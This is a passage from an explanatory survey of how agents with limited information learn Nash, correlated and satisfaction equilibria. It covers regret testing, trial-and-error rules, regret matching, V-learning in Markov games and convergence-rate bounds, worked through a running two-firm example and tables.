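4. If some action did better during calls than the hat did in ordinary rounds, by more than a tolerance τ, the agent picks a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance. Otherwise it keeps its hat for another day.

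The calls let the agent estimate its regret for not having played each action all day. Suppose agent 1's hat holds only B tickets, agent 2's holds only A tickets, and each takes a call in 2 per cent of rounds. Agent 1 averages about 0.60 in ordinary rounds and 0.89 when it plays A during a call. Agent 2 averages 0.11 in ordinary rounds and 0.50 when it plays B during a call. Both differences exceed a tolerance of 0.05, so both agents will almost certainly pick new hats if the day is long enough. If both hats held only A tickets, each agent would average 0.89 in ordinary rounds and 0.60 when it played B during a call, and both would keep their hats.

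This rule gives the guarantee for two-agent games mentioned earlier. With suitable settings, behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. The agents never know that they have reached an equilibrium, and an unlucky run of payoffs can make them leave it. The proof compares the chance of leaving an equilibrium with the chance of finding one.

The chance that an agent near equilibrium gives up its hat shrinks exponentially with the length of the day, because averages over a long day are rarely misleading. The chance of finding an equilibrium, however, stays above a minimum that does not depend on the day's length. If both agents are dissatisfied, both probably redraw, and there is a fixed chance that they draw the two hats of an equilibrium. If only one is dissatisfied, it may first draw a hat that makes the other dissatisfied too. In matching pennies,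 suppose the agent that wants to match always plays heads, and the other agent redraws and gets a hat that plays heads 40 per cent of the time. The first agent would now do better with tails, and the second would do better playing tails every time, so both redraw and may land on the equilibrium.

The 2003 impossibility theorem does not apply, because it covers only deterministic rules and the agents here choose their hats at random. The drawback is the time required. For two actions per agent and ε = 0.1, the bounds in Foster and Young's proof require a tolerance of about 0.0002, one call per 77,000 rounds, hats of 54,000 tickets and days of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, a single day would last 21 years. Shorter days may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

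For any given settings, the proof also excludes games in which one action is almost, but not quite, as good as any other whatever the opponent does. An agent that plays such an action may take a very long time to notice a regret larger than its tolerance, and by then the other agent may have changed its strategy. Foster and Young found no game in which this makes the rule fail, but they also found no proof that it never does. They avoid the problem by tightening all the settings in stages, which makes behaviour converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-agent game. However, both agents must enter each new stage at the same random moment, which would be very hard to arrange for agents that do not know they have an opponent.

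### More than two agents

With three or more agents, some can be satisfied while others are still searching. All of them will end up searching only if the dissatisfied agents can make the satisfied ones dissatisfied. Germano and Lugosi's *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* proves that they can in almost all games, except those whose payoffs coincide in special ways. Unless the satisfied agents' strategies are already part of an approximate equilibrium, there is some minimum chance that the others' random draws will give at least one satisfied agent a regret above its tolerance. That agent then starts searching too, and eventually all the agents may be searching at once.

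Germano and Lugosi also prove a stronger kind of convergence. In their rule, agents tighten their settings in stages. At each new stage, an agent searches only near the strategy it used at the end of the last one, unless its regret is large, in which case it searches everywhere again. In almost all games, the agents' strategies then converge with probability one to a single Nash equilibrium. This also holds for agents that see only their own payoffs, if each agent tests each action in a few randomly chosen rounds of every period.

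The result still assumes that all agents use the same settings and start each period together. Talebi conjectures that the staged version fails if agents enter the stages at different times. The search is also close to exhaustive. Germano and Lugosi estimate that the version with fixed settings needs a number of rounds that grows like 1/εᶜ, where C is at least proportional to the total number of actions of all agents. For ten agents with two actions each, that total is 20, and if C were also 20, halving ε would multiply the number of rounds by about a million. The rule also doesn't favour any particular equilibrium. In Talebi's simulations, it stayed near whichever approximate mixed equilibrium it reached first.

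### Learning by trial and error

If a game has a pure equilibrium, agents don't need to average their payoffs over long periods. In Young's trial-and-error rule, each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood. An agent is usually content, which means it plays its benchmark action but tries a different one with a small probability ε. It responds to the resulting payoff as follows.

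| Mood | Action | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, not experimenting | Benchmark | Becomes watchful | Stays content | Becomes hopeful |
| Content, experimenting | Another action | Stays content, drops the new action | Stays content, drops the new action | Stays content, adopts the new action and payoff as benchmarks |
| Watchful | Benchmark | Becomes discontent | Becomes content | Becomes hopeful |
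| Hopeful | Benchmark | Becomes watchful | Becomes content | Becomes content, adopts the new payoff as benchmark |

A discontent agent plays at random. After each round it may become content, taking the action it just played and the payoff it just received as its new benchmarks. Young calls the probability that it becomes content the response function. This can be any function bounded away from 0 and 1, though it would naturally rise with the new payoff and fall with the old benchmark payoff.

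The moods let an agent distinguish payoff changes caused by its own experiments from those caused by other agents. If its experiment fails, it returns to its previous action. If its payoff changes when it hasn't experimented, another agent must have changed its action, so it waits one more round to see whether the change lasts. Suppose the two firms start at (A,B), both content, with benchmark payoffs of 0.1 and 0.6. If agent 2 tries A, it earns 0.9 and keeps A, which puts the firms at (A,A). Agent 1 becomes hopeful and then content. The table follows a longer path that begins when agent 1 tries B.

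| Round | Joint action | Payoffs | Agent 1 afterwards | Agent 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B,B) | 0.5, 0.5 | Content, benchmarks B and 0.5 | Watchful, benchmarks B and 0.6 |
| 2 | (B,B) | 0.5, 0.5 | Content | Discontent |
| 3 | (B,A) | 0.6, 0.1 | Hopeful | Discontent |
| 4 | (B,A) | 0.6, 0.1 | Content, benchmarks B and 0.6 | Discontent |
| 5 | (B,B) | 0.5, 0.5 | Watchful | Discontent |
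| 6 | (B,B) | 0.5, 0.5 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 7 | (A,A) | 0.9, 0.9 | Content, benchmarks A and 0.9 | Content, benchmarks A and 0.9 |

In rounds 3 to 6, agent 2's random play raises agent 1's expectations and then disappoints them. Once both agents are discontent, they can jump to any joint action. Agent 2 could also have played B in round 3 and become content at (B,B), so this search often ends at the lower-payoff equilibrium.

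An equilibrium lasts because a single experiment cannot end it. If agent 1 tries B at (A,A), it earns 0.6 and goes back. Agent 2 becomes watchful when its payoff drops to 0.1, but it earns 0.9 again in the next round and is content. Agent 2 becomes discontent only if agent 1 experiments twice in a row. With ε at 0.01, one of the two agents does this about once in 5,000 rounds. At (A,B), any single experiment succeeds, and one occurs about every 50 rounds. As ε shrinks, the wait at (A,A) grows like 1/ε² and the wait at (A,B) like 1/ε, so the agents spend an increasing share of their time in equilibrium.

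Young proves that if a game has a pure equilibrium and is interdependent, the agents play a pure equilibrium in any desired share of rounds below 100 per cent, provided ε is small enough. A game is interdependent if every group of agents that leaves someone out can change the payoff of at least one agent outside the group by changing its own actions. Agents affect one another only through payoffs, so without interdependence discontent might not spread to everyone. Games without ties between payoffs are always interdependent.

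With two agents, the condition is unnecessary. The trial-and-error rule even works in the earlier three-action game whose only pure equilibrium is (Z,Z). The winner of a round eventually loses, becomes discontent and then makes the other agent discontent too, so both can switch to Z at once.

Three agents that see only their own payoffs can fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose agent 3 always earns 0.5, and agents 1 and 2 have a pure equilibrium only when agent 3 plays right. If agent 3 starts out content with left, trying right does not raise its payoff and nothing the others do can change its mood, so it stays with left forever and the three agents never settle on a pure equilibrium.

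A simpler rule without moods is enough in many games. In a rule Young studied with Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma, an agent occasionally experiments and keeps a new action only if its payoff rises. They showed that this works if, from every joint action, some sequence of best replies by one agent at a time leads to a pure equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly all games with many agents, no ties and a pure equilibrium meet this condition, so moods matter mainly in smaller games and in games with special structure.

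The exact comparisons in the rule also assume that a joint action always gives the same payoffs. A commuter's journey time, for example, varies with the weather, and an agent that became watchful at every small change would rarely be content. Young shows that agents that ignore payoff changes below a threshold reach approximate equilibria, provided each group can change some outsider's payoff by more than that threshold. Extending the rule to mixed equilibria is harder because an agent would have to average its payoff over many rounds, and an unlucky sample could always change its mood.

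### Why play never settles for good

Under the trial-and-error rule, the agents keep experimenting and so keep leaving equilibrium. A different rule would not fully solve this, since *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proves that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs makes play converge with probability one to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. This is consistent with the success of trial and error because the two results concern different kinds of convergence.

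| Goal | Can agents that see only their own payoffs achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Play a pure equilibrium in every round from some round on | No rule does so in almost all games that have one (Babichenko) |
| Play a pure equilibrium in a share of rounds that tends to 100 per cent | No rule with finite memory does so in almost all games that have one (Babichenko (2010), an earlier version) |
| Play a pure equilibrium in, say, 99 per cent of rounds | Yes, in interdependent games that have one (Young) |
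| Use strategies that form an ε-equilibrium from some round on | Yes, in almost all games (Germano and Lugosi; Babichenko) |

An agent can never be certain what an experiment showed. Suppose agent 1 repeatedly plays A and gets 0.9, then tries B and gets 0.6. This suggests that A is the better reply. But agent 2 may have been experimenting in the same round, in which case the 0.6 is B's payoff against a different action. More tests make this error less likely, but some chance of error remains after any finite number. If agent 1 stops testing, it may be stuck with the wrong action forever, but if it never stops, it leaves the equilibrium infinitely often.

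A little extra knowledge can remove this difficulty. Talebi reports another theorem by Babichenko, which shows that play can converge with probability one to a pure equilibrium in almost all games if each agent knows how many agents there are, or if each has its own index number. Agents with index numbers could, for instance, take turns experimenting, so that no two experiment at once. Taking turns does not help in every game, because an agent whose payoff never changes learns nothing from experimenting.

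Agents that see only their own payoffs can reach an approximate equilibrium because an ε-equilibrium can include occasional experiments, as in the earlier example of two firms that each try B in one round out of twenty. Agents can therefore keep experimenting forever without leaving the set of ε-equilibria. Talebi contrasts this set, within which agents can vary their strategies, with a pure equilibrium, which is a single point.

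### Rules that select good outcomes

Both firms would earn more at (A,A) than at (B,B), but nothing described so far makes them more likely to end up at (A,A) for that reason. The response function that discontent agents use has some influence on which equilibrium they play. Talebi ran the trial-and-error rule on a game with two pure equilibria, one paying 2 to each agent and the other paying 1 to one agent and 4 to the other. He tried three response functions, each in 200 runs of 50,000 rounds, and the agents spent about 47, 72 and 13 per cent of their equilibrium time at the first equilibrium. He found no general way to choose the function.

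Pradelski and Young's *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* gives a learning rule for agents that see only their own payoffs. An agent is more likely to accept a new action the more it gains from it, and a discontent agent is more likely to become content the higher its payoff. In almost all games with a pure equilibrium, the agents spend nearly all their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest welfare, if they experiment rarely enough. In games without a pure equilibrium, the long-run probability of each joint action depends on its welfare and on the most that any single agent could gain by deviating from it. The agents can therefore spend most of their time at an outcome with high welfare even though some agent would gain by deviating.

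*Achieving Pareto Optimality through Distributed Learning* (2014), by Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao, aims for the highest welfare instead of an equilibrium. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and agents have only two moods, content and discontent. A content agent experiments with probability εᶜ, where c is at least the number of agents. If its action and payoff match its benchmarks, it stays content. If either differs, it adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmarks with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it just received, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent agent plays at random and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u).

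Although the agents decide separately, they are more likely to settle on joint actions with higher welfare. If two discontent agents play a joint action with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the chance that both settle there is ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) = ε^(2−W), where W = u₁ + u₂ is the joint action's welfare. For the two firms with ε = 0.01, this is about 0.40 at (A,A), 0.01 at (B,B) and 0.0025 at (A,B). Experiments are about equally likely to disturb any settled state, so the agents spend roughly forty times as long at (A,A) as at (B,B).

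Both rules favour (A,A) in this game, but they differ when the best outcome is not an equilibrium. Suppose playing B against A earned 0.95 instead of 0.6. Then B would be better for each agent whatever the other did, and (B,B) would be the only equilibrium. Agents that follow the rule of Pradelski and Young would spend most of their time there and earn 0.5 each. Agents that follow the 2014 rule would mostly play (A,A) and earn 0.9 each, although either could earn 0.95 by switching to B alone. The 2014 rule is therefore attractive if one designer programs all the agents, but if they have different owners, each owner has a reason to replace it.

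The 2014 rule also requires an interdependent game, because one agent's search must be able to unsettle the others. Its guarantee applies in the limit as ε goes to zero, but the rule slows down as ε shrinks. Two agents with ε = 0.01 and c = 2 experiment about once in 5,000 rounds between them, so if they first settle at (B,B), they stay there for thousands of rounds. Ten agents with the same ε and c = 10 would together experiment about once in 10¹⁹ rounds. A larger ε speeds up the search but weakens the bias toward high welfare. Every rule in this section must be slow in some games. According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), there are games in which any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents to reach an ε-equilibrium, if ε is small enough.

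### Seeing how others in the same role are doing

A commuter may hear how long other people's journeys took without knowing which routes they took. Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019), in *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory*, study agents with this kind of information. The agents form two large populations, one for each role in a two-agent game. In every round, each agent picks an action, plays it against every member of the other population and earns the average payoff. It then learns the highest payoff that anyone in its own population earned, but not which action produced it.

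If an agent's payoff is close enough to the highest payoff, it is content and repeats its action. Otherwise it becomes discontent and picks an action at random. Not every agent reconsiders in every round. Each population also includes a few committed agents, at least one per action, that never change their action.

Because some committed agent is always playing each action, the highest payoff is always what a best reply would earn. An agent can therefore compare its own payoff with the highest one to tell whether it is playing a best reply, without knowing its payoff function, seeing the other population or experimenting itself. If the uncommitted agents never make mistakes, play settles with probability one in a state where all of them are content and playing approximate best replies. Agents that see only their own payoffs cannot settle at a pure equilibrium in this way. Experimentation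 continues in this setting too, but only the committed agents do it.

When agents occasionally make mistakes, they move between equilibria and spend the most time at those that take the most simultaneous mistakes to upset. These need not be the equilibria with the highest payoffs. Suppose each role in the example has 100 agents, of whom one is committed to A and one to B. A is the better reply only if more than 4/7 of the other population plays it. At (A,A), 99 agents in each population play A, and 42 of them must deviate before B becomes the better reply. At (B,B), only one agent in each population plays A, and 57 others must join it before A becomes the better reply. By Block and colleagues' theorem, the ratio of time at (A,A) to time at (B,B) shrinks like ε¹⁵, where ε is the chance of a mistake. When mistakes are rare, the agents therefore spend nearly all their time at (B,B), where the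 payoff is 0.5, rather than at (A,A), where it is 0.9.

Pure equilibria have a large advantage over mixed ones for the same reason. The number of mistakes needed to upset a pure equilibrium grows in proportion to the population, while a single mistake is enough to start play moving away from a mixed one.

Block and colleagues also let agents see which action earned the highest payoff, but this extra information can keep them from reaching an equilibrium. Discontent agents then choose only between their own last action and the best replies they remember. If they remember only the last round, they behave much like agents that play best replies with some inertia, and in some games they can cycle without ever coming close to an equilibrium. Agents that see only the highest payoff avoid this because they search among all actions.

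With a long enough memory, play comes close to equilibrium in almost all games. Agents that go round a cycle of best replies remember all the actions in it, and by choosing among these at random they can hit on the proportions of a mixed equilibrium. But pure equilibria are no longer sure to have an advantage, and Block and colleagues give an example in which the agents favour a mixed equilibrium over a pure one.

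## Is a correlated equilibrium easier to reach with little information?

Rules that reach a Nash equilibrium in nearly every game from little information rely on some kind of random search, which can take an enormous number of rounds. Much simpler learners can reach a correlated equilibrium. Each agent tracks its own regret and moves towards the actions it regrets not having played, without testing whether play has reached an equilibrium.

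### Two kinds of regret

External regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round, with the others' moves unchanged. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned under the best rule that assigns a replacement to each action, such as "where I played rock, play paper; where I played paper, play scissors". Such a rule may replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is at least as large as external regret.

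External regret and swap regret can differ widely. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Both play rock for 100 rounds, then paper for 100, then scissors for 100. Every round is a tie, so each earns 0. An agent that always played rock would have had 100 ties, 100 losses and 100 wins, which also totals 0. The same holds for paper and scissors, so external regret is zero. But if one agent had played paper in place of rock, scissors in place of paper and rock in place of scissors, it would have won all 300 rounds. Fictitious play produces nearly this record when both agents start alike.

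To connect regret with equilibrium, treat the record of play as a probability distribution that gives each joint action the share of rounds in which it occurred. Imagine a referee who draws one past round at random and tells each agent only its own action from that round. An agent that plans to play k whenever the referee tells it j changes its average payoff by

D(j,k) = Σ z(s) [u(k, others' actions in s) − u(s)].

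The sum runs over the joint actions s in which the agent plays j, z(s) is the share of rounds in which s occurred, and u is the agent's payoff function. D(j,k) is also the agent's average regret for not having replaced j by k. A distribution is a correlated equilibrium if D(j,k) is at most zero for every agent and every pair of actions. So if every agent's average swap regret is at most ε, the record is a correlated equilibrium up to ε. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) prove that the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all these regrets vanish, however the agents chose their actions.

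Low external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The record of ties meets this condition. But an agent told to play rock can infer that the other was also told to play rock, and would do better with paper. A coarse correlated equilibrium does not rule out gains like this, which come from using what one's own instruction reveals.

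The standard can be easy to meet. In the four rounds used earlier to illustrate regret, the two firms play each joint action once. Each firm's only positive regret is 0.025 a round, for not playing B whenever it played A. Their record of play is already a correlated equilibrium to within 0.025, although they mismatch in half the rounds.

### Regret matching

The rule that Hart and Mas-Colell propose is called regret matching. Let R(j,k) be D(j,k) if that is positive and zero otherwise. An agent that played j in the last round

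- switches to each other action k with probability R(j,k)/μ, and
- plays j again with the remaining probability.

The constant μ must be large enough to leave some chance that the agent repeats its last action. Talebi gives the condition μ > 2M(K − 1), where K is the agent's number of actions and M is a bound on the size of its payoffs. The agent computes its regrets from its own payoff function and the others' past actions, so the rule is uncoupled. The agent stores only K(K − 1) running averages.

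For the two firms, μ = 2 is large enough. Suppose they start at (A,B). Agent 1 earned 0.1 and would have earned 0.5 with B, so its regret is 0.4 and it switches with probability 0.2. Agent 2 earned 0.6 and would have earned 0.9 with A, so it switches with probability 0.15. In the next round they are at (B,B) with probability 0.17, at (A,A) with probability 0.12 and at (B,A) with probability 0.03, and otherwise they remain at (A,B). As with best replies, the chance of staying put is essential. Hart and Mas-Colell note that without it the pair could keep alternating between (A,B) and (B,A), and no distribution over those two joint actions alone is a correlated equilibrium.

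If every agent in a finite game follows regret matching, the record of play converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria, however many agents there are. But the record need not settle on one point of the set. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that unless it converges to a pure Nash equilibrium, it keeps leaving the set, though by ever smaller distances. In Talebi's simulation, short-run play under regret matching kept fluctuating.

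The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the rule. An opponent that knows an agent is using regret matching can keep that agent's regret positive. Hart and Mas-Colell protect against this with a second rule, in which the agent treats the switching probabilities as a random process and draws its next action from that process's long-run distribution. Its average regrets then shrink in proportion to 1/√t, whatever the others do. A simpler rule has a similar guarantee for external regret alone. Under it, the agent plays each action with probability proportional to its regret for not having always played that action.

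### Learning from one payoff per round

An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot compute what paper would have earned in the rounds when it played rock. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, have the agent estimate it from the rounds when it did play paper. The agent multiplies each payoff from those rounds by p(rock)/p(paper), the ratio of the probabilities it gave to the two actions in that round. In any round, the chance of playing paper times this ratio equals the chance of playing rock, so the estimate is right on average.

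For example, if a firm plays A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, it counts each payoff from B nine times when it estimates what B would have earned in place of A. The estimates become very noisy when an agent rarely plays an action, and impossible when it never does, so it has to keep trying every action. With this change, the record still approaches correlated equilibrium, even though no agent knows its payoff function or how many others are playing.

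Standard bounds on external regret show how much payoff-only feedback slows learning. Over T rounds, an agent with K actions can keep its regret within the order of √(T log K) under full feedback and √(TK log K) under payoff-only feedback. Dividing by T gives the average regret, and an agent with payoff-only feedback needs K times as many rounds to reach the same bound on it. The factor of K is intuitive, since full feedback reveals K payoffs per round and payoff-only feedback reveals one.

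In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) use a payoff-only rule for swap regret. Its bound is larger than their bound for external regret by another factor of √K. The table shows the effect for an agent with 100 actions, leaving out constants.

| Feedback | Regret to keep low | Bound over T rounds | Rounds until average regret is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | External | √(T log K) | about 1,800 |
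| Payoff-only | External | √(TK log K) | about 180,000 |
| Payoff-only | Swap | K√(T log K) | about 18 million |

These figures don't depend on the number of other agents, which is also why approximate correlated equilibria need far less communication than Nash equilibria. Ten agents with two actions each can all reach low regret in a few thousand rounds, while the random search with a two-round memory takes about a million.

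### Where the coordination comes from

Agents can reach a correlated equilibrium without coordinating, even though it is based on coordination, but they cannot reliably reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires no coordination. Hart and Mas-Colell pointed out in their 2003 paper that this seems odd, and suggested, only half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the way the agents learn.

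The definitions of the two equilibria help to explain this. A correlated equilibrium has to satisfy a list of linear inequalities, each involving only one agent's payoffs, so each agent can take care of its own inequalities without knowing anyone else's payoffs. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents' actions to be independent of one another, which no agent controls. Agents that respond to the same past tend to become correlated. Hart and Mas-Colell describe this common history as a natural coordination device, and it takes the place of the imagined referee.

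Rules that do reach Nash equilibria coordinate the agents during learning. In the staged version of regret testing, all agents tighten their settings at the same moment, and in trial-and-error learning, one agent's discontent has to spread to the others through their payoffs. The law is a rule of thumb, though, and two-agent zero-sum games are an exception because of their payoffs.

In such a game, each agent's best fixed action against the other's average strategy earns what the agent actually earned per round plus its average external regret. The actual earnings add up to zero, so the two best payoffs add up to the sum of the average regrets. That sum is also the total of what each agent could gain by deviating alone from the average strategies, so if both regrets are small, the average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. With payoff-only feedback, this total gain shrinks like T^(−1/2).

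### When actual play has to converge

The averages can be near an equilibrium even when the agents' current strategies are not. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, show that making the current strategies converge is strictly harder when each agent sees only its own payoffs. Their example is a zero-sum game in which agent 1 loses one unit to agent 2 with the following probabilities, where d is a small positive or negative number.

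| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays top** | 2/3 − d | 1/3 + d |
| **Agent 1 plays bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Agent 2's equilibrium strategy is to play each column half the time, whatever d is. Agent 1's equilibrium strategy depends on d, so it has to learn d. But when agent 2 plays its equilibrium strategy, agent 1 loses half the time in either row and learns nothing about d. If agent 2 plays left with probability 1/2 + q, agent 1's chance of losing with top is 1/2 + q/3 − 2qd. Agent 1's losses now depend on d, but only through the product qd.

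To tell d from −d, agent 1 needs about 1/(qd)² rounds. If both agents must stay within a gap g of equilibrium in every round, then q and any d whose sign agent 1 has not yet identified can be at most of order g. T must therefore be at least of order 1/g⁴, so the gap cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4).

Agents do somewhat better if the gap only has to be small in expectation. They can then explore widely in a small share g of rounds and play their best estimate in the rest. The gT rounds of exploration give estimates with an error of about 1/√(gT), which equals g when g is T^(−1/3). One of Fiegel and colleagues' rules works this way, but both agents must explore in the same rounds. To do this, they share a random number drawn once at the start, so the learning process reintroduces some coordination.

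Other work from 2025 and 2026 has come closer to these limits. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each agent plays the running average of the strategies that another learning rule would have produced. With full feedback, the agent can work out the information that the other rule requires. With payoff-only feedback, it must first estimate the payoffs of all its actions, which slows convergence to about T^(−1/5). *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) achieves the T^(−1/4) rate in a broader class of zero-sum games, in which strategies are points in convex sets.

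Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle. In the example, agent 1 could estimate 2/3 − d directly from the rounds in which it played top and agent 2 played left, even if agent 2 never left its equilibrium strategy. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, use these observations in a rule whose actual strategies converge at the rate T^(−1/2) with high probability. The agents keep their strategies fixed over blocks of rounds that double in length. Between blocks they re-estimate the payoff table and solve the estimated game, with a penalty for giving any action a probability near zero. They cannot discard actions just because they look bad, since they sometimes have to play a bad joint action to learn how good another one is.

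The table gives the order of magnitude of the rounds needed for a gap of 0.01, without constants.

| What must be near equilibrium | What each agent sees | Best rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategies | Own payoff | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Current strategies, on average over chance | Own payoff | T^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Current strategies, with high probability | Own payoff | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |
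| Current strategies, with high probability | Own payoff and opponent's action | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

### Games with a changing state

Regret rules extend to Markov games if the agents take account of where their actions lead. In the V-learning of Jin and colleagues, agents play episodes of H steps and observe only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. For each state and step, an agent runs a separate payoff-only learning rule and keeps an estimate V of what it can still earn from there. After each action, the agent

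1. adds the payoff it has just received to its V for the next state,
2. moves its V for the current state towards that sum, plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits and so encourages exploration, and
3. passes the same sum, without the bonus, to the learning rule for the current state as the result of its action.

Earlier algorithms estimated a value for every joint action in every state. With ten agents and ten actions each, that is ten billion numbers per state. V-learning keeps one number per state and step, along with each agent's own action probabilities. The number of episodes needed to come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium grows like H⁵SK/ε², where S is the number of states and K is now the largest number of actions any single agent has. For a correlated equilibrium, K² replaces K. As in games without states, the number of agents hardly affects how many episodes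 are needed.

The final strategies in V-learning don't converge, so its output replays past strategies instead. An agent draws a past episode at random, and at each step it plays the strategy it used on one of its earlier visits to the current state, chosen at random with more weight on recent visits. For the result to be a coarse correlated equilibrium, all agents must draw the same episodes and the same visits. They can learn without exchanging anything, but they need the same random seed before they use what they have learned.

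The seed plays the same role as the shared coin in the example of the two firms, which would mismatch half the time if each tossed its own coin. In two-agent zero-sum games, the agents can draw independently and still get an approximate Nash equilibrium, just as their average strategies formed one in games without states.

### Opponents whose actions are hidden

V-learning's guarantee holds when all agents use it. An agent has a much harder task when its opponent may do anything. Tian, Wang and colleagues prove in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) that if the agent cannot see the opponent's actions, its external regret over N episodes can be of order √(2^H × N) or N, whichever is smaller. The average regret can therefore stay large until the number of episodes is of order 2^H, which is about a billion for H = 30 steps per episode.

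Their proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent is in one of at most two states and chooses between two actions, one of which is correct. The opponent scrambles the moves between states with fresh random bits in every episode, so the agent cannot tell from the next state whether its last action was correct. The agent gets a high payoff only at the end, and only if all H actions were correct. It can do no better than trying the 2^H combinations one by one. A fixed policy that plays the correct actions would succeed every time, which is why the regret is so large.

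According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), even an agent that sees its opponent's actions can still have regret exponential in H if the opponent follows a fixed but hidden policy that depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Neither result contradicts V-learning's guarantee, which applies when all agents follow the same algorithm, so no agent faces an arbitrary opponent.

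Tian and colleagues therefore set a lower target, the payoff that the agent would get at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. Their variant of V-learning falls short of it by a total of order N^(2/3), however many actions the opponent has. This target is weak because it does not rise when the opponent plays badly. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises it by computing the equilibrium value as if the opponent could use, in each state, only the strategies it did use there at some point. Against an opponent that never changes its policy, the shortfall from this new target equals external regret. The paper's algorithm has a total shortfall of order √N in that case and N^(2/3) in the worst case, and it adapts to how much the opponent varies without needing that amount as an input.

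The worst case comes from outdated averages. Suppose the agent loses nothing in a state late in the game for the first 990,000 of a million episodes, then loses one unit there in each of the last 10,000. The running average of its loss ends at only 0.01. A learning rule at an earlier step that relies on this average records a total loss of about 50, when the agent actually lost 10,000. Giving more weight to recent episodes shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. A second paper by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, where K is the number of episodes, shows that with a fixed schedule of updates the earlier algorithm cannot achieve regret better than N^(2/3).

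The second paper also gives an algorithm that achieves √N against any opponent, even one that chooses its policy after seeing the agent's policy for that episode. The agent keeps many tables, each a complete guess at the future losses from every state. Across episodes, it gives more weight to tables whose predictions at successive steps fit together. Within an episode, it mixes the tables' strategies in proportions that vary from state to state. This limits the damage from outdated estimates.

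The number of episodes grows at the best possible rate, but the computation does not, because the number of tables can reach (HN + 1)^S. With ten states, ten steps and a thousand episodes, that is about 10⁴⁰ tables. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can match the √N rate.

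## What if an agent learns only whether it is satisfied?

All the learners so far received at least one number after each round, but some agents get less. Only the receiver can measure how well a radio signal arrives, and sending the transmitter a detailed report would use capacity that the network needs for data. The receiver can instead send back one bit indicating whether reception was good enough.

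"Satisfied" has two meanings in this literature. Both give a one-bit answer, but they require very different information. Suppose both firms in the running example play B and earn 0.5 each. In some papers, a firm with a threshold of 0.4 is then satisfied. Anyone who can compare 0.5 with 0.4 can tell the firm that it is satisfied, so the firm never has to see its payoff. Other papers call an agent satisfied only if it is already playing a best reply. To know that, the firm must also know that A would have earned 0.1, which requires either its payoff function and the other firm's action, or a long series of experiments.

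### Passing a threshold

*Satisfaction Equilibrium* (Ross and Chaib-draa, 2006) proposed the threshold version for agents that know little about their environment or one another. A satisfaction equilibrium is a joint action at which every agent meets its own threshold. *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues, 2011) removed payoffs from the definition. Instead, each agent has a separate list of satisfactory actions for each combination of the others' actions, and at equilibrium every agent plays an action from the list that matches what the others are playing.

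Both papers use the same learning rule:

- An agent that was satisfied in the last round repeats its action.
- An agent that was not satisfied draws an action at random, and every action has some chance.

With thresholds of 0.4, the two firms have two satisfaction equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B). If each firm chooses its first action by tossing a coin, they start at (A,A) a quarter of the time and stay there. From (A,B), agent 1 earns 0.1 and redraws, while agent 2 earns 0.6 and keeps B, so agent 1 soon draws B as well. The same happens from (B,A) with the roles reversed, so the firms end at (B,B) three quarters of the time.

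With thresholds of 0.8, only (A,A) satisfies the firms. At every other joint action both earn at most 0.6, so both redraw and have a one-in-four chance of choosing (A,A). They reach it in four rounds on average and never leave. The higher threshold raises their average final payoff from 0.6 to 0.9, although neither firm observes more than before.

In this example, both satisfaction equilibria are also Nash equilibria, but neither concept implies the other. In the earlier variant where B earns 0.95 against A, (A,A) is not a Nash equilibrium, but it satisfies two firms with thresholds of 0.8. In Ross and Chaib-draa's experiments, agents generally settled on joint strategies with no alternative that was better for everyone, and these were not always Nash equilibria. Conversely, (B,B) is a Nash equilibrium that leaves both firms unsatisfied at a threshold of 0.8. It remains a Nash equilibrium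 even if each firm's payoff is 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise, because neither firm can reach 0.8 by switching alone. The two concepts coincide when "satisfied" means playing a best reply.

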